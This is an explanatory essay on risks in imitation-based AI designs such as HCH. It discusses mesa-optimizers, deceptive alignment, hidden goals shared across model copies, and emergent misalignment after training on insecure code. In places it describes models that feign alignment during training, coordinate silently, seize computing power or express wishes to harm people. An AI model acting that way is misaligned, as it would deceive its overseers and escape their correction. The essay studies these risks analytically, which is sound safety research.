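*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to lower the loss, is an optimizer because it searches among possible networks. If the resulting network also carries out a search, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to give a low loss on the training questions.

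Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Likewise, two imitators could give identical answers to every recorded question, one by applying thousands of rules of thumb and the other by searching.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so training doesn't favour either goal. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the program may head for the red objects as skilfully as it used to find doors.

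An imitator could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in every recorded choice between transit designs, the person picked the one that would carry the most riders. A model could predict all these choices by searching for the design with the most riders. Then the tree produces a design that carries the most riders because it demolishes a neighbourhood. The person would reject it at once, but the model would recommend it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned. They add that researchers have a very poor understanding of what leads training to produce mesa-optimizers.

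Christiano distinguishes two ways for optimization to get into an imitator. The first is through the imitation itself. People plan, so a good imitator of a person has to reproduce some planning. When the human at the top of the transit tree thinks ahead about which subquestions would settle the matter, a faithful model does something similar. The second is that the model might contain a search with some objective, which produces the human's answer because it finds that doing so would serve that objective.

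Copied planning is no threat in itself, because it is part of what the argument for substitution asks the model to reproduce. It becomes a threat only if the copy is bad in a dangerous way. A search behind the imitation threatens inheritance more directly. The human's answers are then a means to something else, and the model will stop giving them when they no longer serve its objective. (One commenter found the distinction confusing, since a model that imitates an optimizer is an optimizer too, and real models probably do some of both.)

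### Planning without the human's limits

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger 2019) describes how copied planning could go wrong. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation of the process behind human decisions, including planning. But the model won't recover that process exactly. It may end up with a planner whose aims or limits differ from the human's, and a capable planner with the wrong aims is dangerous.

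Krueger's example is a person who plans only so far ahead, or whose desire for something has an upper limit. We can write such a person's planning as a search for the plan that maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(u(s_t),\, c\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world $t$ steps from now, $u$ is how much of the desired thing it contains, $T$ is how far ahead the person looks, and $c$ is the amount beyond which more is no better. Removing $T$ and $c$ makes the formula shorter and the planner far more ambitious. Real human planning also includes habits, blind spots and the tendency to get tired, all of which take a long time to describe. Krueger therefore expected superhuman planning to be the simpler hypothesis.

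A simpler hypothesis starts with more weight, but data can overcome this advantage. Suppose unlimited planning takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than this person's planning. A Bayesian imitator that halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit initially favours unlimited planning by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Each recorded answer that is 256 times as likely under the accurate model of the person as under unlimited planning removes 8 bits of that advantage, so 125 such answers remove all of it.

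A defender of imitation made this argument to Krueger without the numbers. Nobody in the records takes over the world, the defender said, so an ideal predictor would immediately discard any hypothesis in which the person can plan well enough to do so. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network, which he pictured as learning through a series of sudden insights. The network might learn to plan before it learned the human's restrictions, and it would be dangerous in between. A team could avoid this danger by not using the model until it was fully trained, but that is harder with iterated amplification, which uses earlier versions of the model during training.

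Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) develop the defender's case by arguing that an imitator has to explain its whole training record. Even if every recorded action in a few contexts happened to be optimal, it would be cumbersome to explain the record by saying that the person acts like a perfect planner in those contexts and like a human in most others. And nobody could assemble a record of only optimal actions, because people can't tell which actions are optimal.

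They also think the argument conflates two kinds of competence. One is ordinary human thoroughness, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper. The other is pursuing a goal by extreme means, such as securing control of the world to make sure the paper gets finished, which no human has ever done. An imitator that confused the two would predict human behavior badly and have a high loss. If a small change would give it a better explanation of that behavior, training would make the change.

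This is convincing where the records contain answers that distinguish the human from an unlimited planner. But as with the question in Latin, old records can't rule out a planner that keeps to the human's limits except in a new situation, such as having a billion helpers. An accurate model of the person already includes planning, so this exception may take only a few extra bits to describe.

Krueger was unsure how much his argument mattered. He noted that mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless, and that developers could exclude planners by restricting the kinds of model they train. HCH offers another way to reduce the danger. Christiano hoped to break questions down until each was so simple that the model would have to imitate only a small part of what people do. Answering a leaf question about tunnel maintenance takes little planning. But in iterated amplification the model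 later learns to give in one pass the answer a whole group of nodes would have reached, and the group as a whole does plan.

### Predicting a person may take more ability than being one

Yudkowsky argues for the more worrying possibility, that the imitator runs a search to produce its imitation. Suppose someone picks two very large prime numbers, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the two primes. This is easy for the writer, who chose the primes first. A predictor that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about prose that someone polished for hours and a model has to predict in a single pass. He also applies it to human mistakes, because predicting which mistakes a person will make requires information about that person that the person doesn't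 have.

Exact imitation needs more ability than the human has. Yudkowsky compares the model to an alien actress who can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and who would play the part worse if she were drunk. We can't infer whether she is kind from how well she plays kind people.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist asks why this comparison doesn't also prove that a network could predict the answers to clock arithmetic without doing the arithmetic. Researchers who looked inside small networks trained on such sums found that they place the numbers around a circle and calculate from their positions, a method that also works for sums absent from training. The pessimist replies that arithmetic has one right answer and nothing else to learn, whereas predicting nice people requires knowing what niceness is but not being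 nice.

The optimist's better objection is that a difference inside the model must affect its behaviour under some conditions. For example, a program trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to run right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The pessimist asks whether anyone would have predicted that failure in advance, and adds that a model may behave well only to gain trust that it can exploit later. In HCH, someone has to know which training questions to vary before the tree produces the question on which the model fails.

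Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, and Christiano doubts that we can learn much from it about models whose loss is far above that. He imagines playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who reveals each move in advance, but encrypted. A program must break the encryption to play perfectly, but it can win a third of its games without trying to. Similarly, a model could reach a loss low enough to be useful by copying the reasoning steps that people write down.

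Another reader of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that prediction takes computing power. The way to predict someone's systematic mistakes with the least computation is often to repeat the process that led to them. Predicting their random mistakes takes so much computation that a model with limited computing power has no reason to try.

Christiano suggested testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict how a person would reason step by step about the story. The better the step-by-step version does, the more of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning. He judged that existing language models got most of their ability this way, because it was much easier to get them to solve problems by imitating human problem-solving than by arranging text that only a problem-solver could predict. He agreed with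 Yudkowsky that a strong enough predictor would eventually be a powerful optimizer working out how to imitate, but they disagreed about whether that would happen before models became extremely useful.

HCH appears to reduce this risk, because its ability is supposed to come from the number of nodes, and no node has to be cleverer than the person. But large trees need very small errors at each node. If a team tries to reduce those errors by training to an ever lower loss, it gets closer to the conditions in which Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect the imitator to run an internal search.

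A team can make the prediction task easier by recording more of how the person worked. If the record contains only the verdict "B", the model has to do 15 minutes of human thinking before it outputs its first word. If the record contains the person's notes in the order they wrote them, the model can predict each step from the one before.

### A safe imitator that training doesn't produce by default

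Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts Yudkowsky's argument and still hopes to build a safe imitator. Wyeth explains that predicting a person can take far more computation than acting like one. A program that simulates the person can produce a plausible answer from one simulation, but the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the answer the person wrote. If that probability is one in 10,000, estimating it to within about 10% by simulation takes around a million runs. A cleverer method could need far less computation, so training may favour something smarter than a simulation of the person.

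The gap closes if the model's information determines the person's answer, because then a single simulation is enough. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity. As training goes on, these recordings would come from longer and longer before the answer, so that the model can't read off a decision the person has already made. Wyeth would also start from an untrained network rather than a large language model, so that a failure probably wouldn't produce anything much smarter than the person.

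Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large networks isn't safe by default and claims only that some safe method should exist. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is making sure the model never has to predict anything outside the person. HCH partly meets this condition, since a fresh copy's surroundings consist mostly of a written question. But nobody has tried the brain recordings, and Wyeth expects pure imitation to need far more resources than current methods to reach the same ability.

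Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic, and they answer another of Yudkowsky's arguments. He had pointed out that a model able to simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must itself be able to reason that way. In their reconstruction, this reasoning would discover that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its goal, and would then take control. They reply that a planning procedure needs a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what those actions do. Given the goal of manufacturing computers and the option of sending emails, it outputs a list of emails, but no computer gets made until somebody sends them. An imitator would use the procedure to work out what a person would plan, and the argument doesn't show that it would also carry out the plan.

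This reply deals well with copied planning, because being able to plan is different from having a goal that controls the output. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's actress example, where the open question is what controls the output. HCH also narrows the gap between making a plan and carrying it out, because other nodes answer whatever subquestions a node writes and people may act on the final answer. A dangerous plan inside a node could still take effect only through the node's text, and a faithful imitator would write that text only if the person would have.

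### Hypotheses that are themselves agents

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reaches a conclusion like Yudkowsky's by considering which hypotheses a predictor would favour. She assumes that the imitator works roughly like Bayesian reasoning with a preference for simple hypotheses and a limit on computing. Networks may grow large enough to represent something close to a human brain, but a hypothesis that includes a brain starts with very little weight because a brain takes so many bits to describe.

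Someone who understood evolution, culture and physics could also infer many of a brain's features without having each one listed. A hypothesis that makes such inferences could be much shorter than a description of the brain, so it would have more weight. Kosoy expects such a hypothesis to be an agent, because in the theories of rational learning that Kosoy works on, reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from pursuing goals. In another commenter's simpler version of the argument, a model might learn that people use deduction, visual memory and analogy, then search for whichever strategy best fits the question. That search would be simpler than a full account of why the person being imitated uses one strategy and not another.

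One researcher objected that a short program could derive a brain from facts about the world but would take very long to run, so a network that must answer quickly would be more likely to use something else. Kosoy replied that emulating a brain takes so much computation that adding an agent to the emulation would hardly increase the total.

In a related argument, Christiano described a predictor that gives weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are deliberately producing its data to influence whoever uses the predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that whatever distribution the beings draw the data from, a hypothesis that draws from it directly is simpler, because it leaves out the beings. Similarly, we could replace Kosoy's agent with a simpler hypothesis that keeps its method of inference and leaves out its goals. That works if the method can exist without the goals, which Kosoy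 denies. Kosoy's argument is hard to test, because Kosoy thought present language models were not yet capable of the inference it needs and couldn't name a milestone that would show they had become capable of it.

### Whether training would remove a hidden goal

Hubinger's warning about amplifying a model that merely behaves like Bob covers all these cases, since different objectives can produce the same behaviour. He and his colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with some other goal represents the fact that it is in training and that gradient descent would change it if it answered wrongly. It gives the human's answers until it no longer needs to do so to protect its goal. Its training loss could be as low as an honest imitator's.

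Cohen and Hutter object first that the 2019 paper argues only that this could happen, and that its examples come from reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an agent would develop inside the network only because it improved predictions. It could do that without believing that the world continues after the next update or that its outputs have effects there. Even extensive knowledge of the Earth doesn't supply such a belief, because a description of the world as it is doesn't include what would happen if the agent acted differently, which the agent must represent in order to plan. Representing the effects of its outputs would make the agent more complex, with no benefit if outputs have never visibly affected anything.

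This argument holds up well when the model learns from a fixed set of records. But if the person also answers questions from the imitated tree, to address the problem of unfamiliar questions, the training questions depend on what earlier versions of the model wrote. Learning how its outputs affect its later inputs would then give the model some help with prediction, which weakens the case that it would not contain an optimizer with its own goal.

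Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that training would gradually remove the hidden optimizer. To score well, the network must contain a part that works out what the human would answer. During training, the optimizer only ever approves that part's output, which doesn't require an optimizer. Gradient descent should therefore replace it with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use.

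How fast this happens depends on the details. Suppose a share $g$ of the model's output comes from the part that predicts the human, and the rest from elsewhere. The probability of the recorded answer is then

$$p = g\,p_h + (1-g)\,p_o, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p_h$ and $p_o$ are the probabilities that the two sources give to that answer, and $z$ is a number the optimizer sets. The effect on $p$ of a small change in $z$ is

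$$\frac{dp}{dz} = g(1-g)(p_h - p_o).$$

At $z = 10$ the approval is almost total, and $g(1-g)$ is about 0.000045. Training for accuracy then hardly changes whatever sets $z$. Most of any change would have to come from a general preference for simplicity, for instance through the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at every step.

Cohen and Hutter also appeal to simplicity, and they don't claim to have proved that the optimizer will disappear. They acknowledge that their argument gets more complicated if the optimizer and the part that predicts the human share parameters. They still expect the optimizer to fade in that case, much as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if its training continued with pictures alone. That seems likely if training continues long enough, but nobody knows how long that would take.

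Hubinger would rather choose the model's goal than hope it doesn't develop one. But he accepts that most agents would be dangerous even if their goal were to imitate someone. For example, an agent might seize more computers in order to simulate the person better. His solution is to define the model's objective over its own outputs rather than the state of the world, so that it gains nothing by changing the world. Yudkowsky asked why this would stop an agent from seeking more computing power, and whether Hubinger was picturing an old chess program with a known objective or a modern network. Hubinger replied that he was describing the model to aim for, and that getting training to produce it was a separate problem. He and several co-authors have called prediction the easiest case they know of that problem, because the objective is so simple.

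### Planning that researchers have found inside language models

Language models sometimes plan ahead, and researchers can now see part of how they do it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended its second line with "rabbit". Internal features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features there and activated one for "green", the likely ending changed. The same intervention at any other point in the line had no effect.

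"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding words the model had planned in advance in about half of the poems examined. The paper's method explains a simplified stand-in for the model, and it gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. Something inside the model must cause it both to produce a particular later word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

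The models did less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words had. *What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it's unclear how common the ability is.

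Whether an imitator could contain an optimizer with its own goal depends partly on what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from places where changing the network's state changes the rhyme. Being able to read off a later output doesn't show that the network planned it, since the later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 are also predictable, and counting needs no plan.

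Planning a rhyme before writing the line is not evidence of a separate goal. The aim of finding a rhyme comes from the request for a couplet, and the plan is finished once the line ends. People who write verse also think of the rhyme first, so this looks like the planning we would expect in a copy of a person.

It isn't evidence that separate goals are absent, either. These methods trace a single word back to its causes, and a hidden goal might affect many answers without being detectable from any one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from broader actions, such as a refusal or a suggestion, but say there has been little work of this kind. The models they studied are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and in their results planning increases with model size.

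Hanna and Ameisen offer an explanation that favours pure imitators. During training on recorded text, the model always gets the correct earlier words, even where it would have written something else. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text still has "an", and the model continues from there. It therefore loses little by planning badly. A model in reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. An HCH team that trained its model only on recorded human answers would avoid that pressure but would lose the benefits of letting the model practise in the tree.

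### The same model at every node

In HCH, one trained network fills every node, so if it contains a hidden objective, all the nodes do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is secretly untrustworthy, and the same chance that a training run produces an untrustworthy model. A tree of 364 nodes then has 3.64 untrustworthy nodes on average, whether it is filled by 364 different people or by one model. With different people, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is untrustworthy, but almost all the others will be trustworthy. With one model, there is a 99% chance that no node is untrustworthy and a 1% chance that every node is.

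The single model is therefore the better choice if one bad node is enough to ruin the answer, while different people are better if they can catch one another's bad answers. An honest engineer who reads a suspiciously low tunnel estimate can ask for a second one, but when the same model writes the estimate, reviews it and gives the second opinion, all three may be wrong in the same direction. Real copies of one human would share their faults too, but these would at least be the faults of someone we know.

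How much the nodes can help one another also depends on what triggers the flaw. If it affects one question in 10,000 at random, it will appear in about 3.6% of runs of the 364-node tree, and the node that reads the bad answer will almost certainly behave normally. If the flaw is tied to a subject, such as questions about the model's own replacement, a tree working on that subject may trigger it at many nodes at once. Copies with the same goal might even coordinate without exchanging messages, since each could predict that the others would reason the same way. Hubinger wants a model whose decision-making ignores this kind of connection between copies.

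HCH's short tasks and lack of memory restrict what any one node can do. One sceptic of Yudkowsky's actress pointed out that her working state would vanish after each word fragment. Any plan she made would have to be stored in the network's parameters or passed along in text that also had to look like a good prediction. This would make a long scheme awkward to carry out, and people could read the messages between nodes.

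These limits do little against a scheme that needs only one answer. A cost estimate that is 5% too low could lead the city to choose design A instead of design B, and it would look like an ordinary estimate. Keeping people in part of the tree helps more. If models fill only the 243 leaves, the 121 people above them don't share the model's hidden objective, and they can notice when its answers are repeatedly biased in the same direction.

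## Giving the same answers without sharing the motives

People trust the human in HCH partly because of the human's motives, meaning the things the human cares about that explain the answers. Training copies the answers, but whether it also copies the motives depends on how the model produces those answers. The model may give the human's answers for a different reason, or through a process that contains nothing we would call a reason, so it can differ from the human even without a goal of its own.

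### Trusting a person and relying on a table

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. When we trust someone, we depend on their good will towards us, whereas when we merely rely on them, we may depend only on their habits, fears or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Shoppers who no longer trust one another can still rely on the security guards to scare off anyone who might poison the food. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, philosophers widely accept that trust is more than reliance.

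Baier adds that trusting someone usually means leaving some decisions to them. A reader of her paper suggested a counterexample, a child sent by a parent to post a letter, who seems to have nothing to decide. Baier replied that the child might find the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or go too far looking for another mailbox, although nobody mentioned sealed mailboxes. The human in HCH is in the child's position whenever a node receives a question nobody foresaw.

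On this account, a model with no good will can be reliable but not trustworthy. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants good answers from the tree, but a thought experiment by another philosopher helps show when it does.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence. The machine can hold any one-hour conversation, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

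Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. The argument for substitution doesn't depend on who is right, because an HCH tree uses only what its nodes write.

Motives are easier to separate from behaviour than intelligence is. Block reviews an older argument that different combinations of mental states can lead to the same behaviour. A person may wince because they are in pain, or because they badly want to seem in pain. Block needed his table because it's hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent, whereas someone can, like Yudkowsky's actress, fake kindness without being kind.

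Suppose a table replaces the human at every node. For each input a node could receive, the table stores the probability that the human would make each move, and a program draws a move from those probabilities. The table has no motives, but it imitates the human exactly, so its tree gives the same distribution of final answers as the human tree. Any imitator that matches the human on every question that arises in the tree produces the same output, whatever its motives and however it would answer other questions.

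Nobody can fill in such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{800}$ strings of 200 words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any record of human answers. A team can collect thousands or perhaps millions of the human's answers, and training has to supply the rest. We then need some reason to expect good answers where nobody has checked. For the human, that reason is largely their motives. Someone who refuses to help a swindler today because they care about the victims will probably refuse tomorrow, even if the swindle is new.

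For an unchecked question $x$, we can write this as a sum over the possible causes $m$ of the answers seen so far:

$$P(\text{good answer to } x \mid \text{record}) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{record})\, P(\text{good answer to } x \mid m).$$

Suppose that real concern for others leads to a good answer to an unfamiliar question 99% of the time, while some shallower cause does so 40% of the time. If we know the human well enough to be 95% sure that they act from concern, the probability that they give a good answer is about 96%. If we think the two causes are equally likely for the imitator, the probability is only about 70%, even if its recorded answers are identical to the human's. Once someone has checked an answer, its cause no longer matters for that question. Where nobody has checked, we expected a good answer from the human because of their motives, so we need evidence that something in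 the imitator makes good answers as likely.

### A refusal that depends on one phrase

In the transit example, suppose design B needs a strip of land whose owner won't sell. A node receives the subquestion "What in the owner's medical records could the city use to make her sell?" The human refuses, because the answer could hurt the owner, who has no part in the conversation.

Suppose the training record contains fifty refusals of this kind, and the phrase "medical records" happens to appear in every refused question and in none of the harmless ones. A model can then match all the human's refusals by refusing whenever a question contains that phrase. It would also pass a test on new questions from the same source, as long as the pattern continued.

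| Subquestion | Human | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| What in the owner's medical records could the city use to make her sell? | Refuses | Refuses |
| What would it cost to build the line around the owner's land? | Answers | Answers |
| The owner goes to hospital every week. How could the city use that to make her sell? | Refuses | Answers |
| How many people at the medical records office would use the new line? | Answers | Refuses |

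The human and the imitator respond differently when a harmless question contains the phrase or a harmful one lacks it. Refusing the question about the medical records office is a nuisance, but whoever reads the refusal can see that something went wrong and ask again. Answering the question about hospital visits is much worse, because it gives the rest of the tree a plan for exploiting a sick woman, and the plan may not contain the phrase that would make other nodes refuse to use it.

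Besides affecting whether the human refuses, concern for the owner can lead to other replies that a rule about a phrase does not produce. The human might suggest that the city offer a better price, ask what the answer is for, or warn the node above that someone is looking for a way to pressure the owner.

The human's concern can also fail to prevent harm in an HCH tree. If a node receives only the question "On which days is the owner away from home?", either the human or a perfect imitator may see no harm in answering. The hospital question is different because the human would have refused to answer it.

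Keyword programs can be convincing. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist. It ranked words, with "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A modern network is far more flexible and is unlikely to base its refusals on one phrase. But it could base them on looser cues, such as an aggressive tone or a mention of illness, that accompanied harm in the record but don't always accompany it elsewhere.

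### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

Researchers have seen simple imitators make this kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, and this rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road ahead, and it drives better.

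De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but some networks also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks learned to predict new examples of the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's behaviour more accurately.

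They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a video game with realistic streets. One imitator received an overhead image and the car's recent path, and another received only the image. The one with the path predicted the recorded driving better (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove little more than half as far, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes imitators of this kind as having low loss on recorded data but performing poorly once they act for themselves.

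An HCH node starts without a history, which removes some of these misleading cues, but a node that makes several moves can see its earlier moves. If the human usually follows a question about cost with another question about cost, the imitator may learn to stay on the subject without learning what makes the human change it. Centaur, the model of human choices, may have made a similar mistake when it kept playing a slot machine after the odds had changed.

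We can't find the cause by collecting more recordings of the same kind, because the brake light and the braking will still occur together. We have to change one without the other, for example by switching the light on to see whether the driver brakes, or by taking the words "medical records" out of a harmful question to see whether the human still refuses. In the notation of causal inference, the imitator has to learn $P(a \mid do(x))$, the probability of action $a$ when someone sets the input $x$ from outside, and not just $P(a \mid x)$, the probability when $x$ arises in the usual way.

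De Haan and colleagues found the right cue by training a single network that could imitate the expert with any chosen set of inputs hidden. To decide which inputs to hide, they either let the different versions act and saw which scored best, or asked the expert about the situations in which the versions disagreed most. Choosing by score worked on every task they reported. Asking the expert helped on the two control tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but was ineffective on the Atari games. They thought this was because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

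That difference matters for HCH because a tree that answers questions about transit or ethics has no score. Its designers would have to rely on asking the human.

### Does a model of a person contain the person's values?

A model that refuses a request because it contains a certain phrase is a poor model of the human, however well it fits the record of the human's answers. Cole Wyeth hopes that a model that represents the human accurately enough will contain the human's values, because those values help determine how the human acts.

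*Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with a case where this seems clear. Suppose we could scan someone's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy would refuse the question about the owner's hospital visits for the same reason as the original. Without a scanner, a program could learn about the person bit by bit, from their behaviour and what is known about psychology and brains. Eventually, Wyeth argues, the person would be "fully reflected inside the program", and it would act as the copy would. Wyeth also suspects that it is very hard to make anything smarter than a person share that person's aims without building it around a model of them.

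A model can logically give all of someone's answers without containing their values. Block's table matches Aunt Bertha in every conversation, but it contains only her replies, not the concerns behind them. A network, however, is far smaller than the table and can't store a reply for every question, so it has to find patterns to fit a large and varied record of answers. A compact way to predict a kind person's refusals may be to work out who would be hurt and how much the kind person would mind. Shortcuts, such as predicting a refusal whenever the phrase "medical records" appears, become less useful as the record broadens. This is a reason to expect a good imitator to contain some of the human's values, though it doesn't establish how many or how accurately.

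Wyeth also points out that some values refer to the person who holds them. Wyeth wants to solve mathematics problems for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if someone else solved them. A copy with that value might want to solve them itself, which isn't quite what the original wanted. Wyeth is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, but thinks only some people's copies would act almost entirely for the original's benefit. Wyeth expects a copy to drift from its original over time unless something prevents this. A node that works for 15 minutes has little time to drift, but HCH still needs a human who has good will toward the people who will read the answer.

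Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), is much more pessimistic about AI in general but allows that imitators are a favourable case. He thinks only two approaches let an AI achieve impressive things in practice. One is to pursue a result by searching for actions that would bring it about, which he expects to make the AI ruthless unless its designers prevent that. For example, an AI taught that lying is bad learns instead that getting caught is bad. The other is to do what a skilled human would do. Byrnes says imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate aren't.

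One reader objected that ordinary people are often ruthless when they have power and can get away with it. Choosing HCH's human carefully would help, but we still wouldn't know how that person would act with far more power.

Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to stay in charge. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box, where they have to create new sciences over what amounts to centuries. He argues that they would have to keep changing their weights, and that something would have to select which new ideas to keep. That selection would need an objective. In the comments, he warned that after enough learning of this kind, "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away" in favour of pursuing the objective ruthlessly. (Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.)

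Another reader replied that developers could keep training the model's character throughout, so that its influence never disappeared. People's existing values also shape how they learn, and this often strengthens those values. The reader thought a good character was more likely than not to survive.

Neither side had an experiment to settle the dispute. For HCH, it matters mainly if the team later uses reinforcement learning to make the tree's answers more useful. The imitator might then change in the same way as the Pac-Man player that stops being nice to the ghosts.

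### Which person do the answers suggest?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a way in which a language model might pick up motives from answers. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people, including what they want and believe. Further training then settles which character the model plays when it talks to users. Each example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. If $c$ is a character, $x$ the question and $y$ the reply in the training data, then roughly

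$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

This would explain a strange result that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They trained language models on replies containing code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

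Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither produced the broad misbehaviour. The educational control is more informative because the assistant writes the same kind of insecure code for a harmless purpose. If training copied only the code, the stated purpose should have made no difference.

The formula shows how the purpose of the code could matter. Suppose a malicious character would slip a security hole into half of its programs, and a helpful one would do so by accident in one program out of a hundred. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 50. But if a teacher asks for an insecure program to show a class, both characters will almost always write one, so the same code hardly changes the odds.

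This is partly good news for HCH, because a language model trained on one person's answers may come to represent a character with motives, not just a list of cues for refusing. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The bad behaviour therefore seems to draw on a type of person the model could already represent.

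But the model might settle on the wrong character. Someone who cares about the landowner and someone who only fears a lawsuit would both refuse to answer the question about her medical records. Their answers would differ when no one could find out, or when the law allows something cruel. Subquestions in HCH often come with little context, which makes it harder to tell from the answers which of these people wrote them. Small details can also suggest an unintended character. In one experiment, models that learned to use outdated bird names began to describe the United States as having 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

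These experiments use narrow training data, but HCH's designers would collect answers on many subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews work on whether this difference matters. Soligo and colleagues found that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow change of behaviour. Minder and colleagues argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and recommend mixing in harmless data.

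A model's apparent character can also depend on its instructions. *Inoculation prompting* means adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, then removing it afterwards. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned from insecure code while an instruction told them they were malicious and evil. Without that instruction, they very rarely showed broad misalignment, but telling them they were evil brought it back fairly easily. Even "You write insecure code" brought some of it back, as did an instruction saying that they wrote secure code. A test with ordinary instructions would not have shown that the models could still behave this way.

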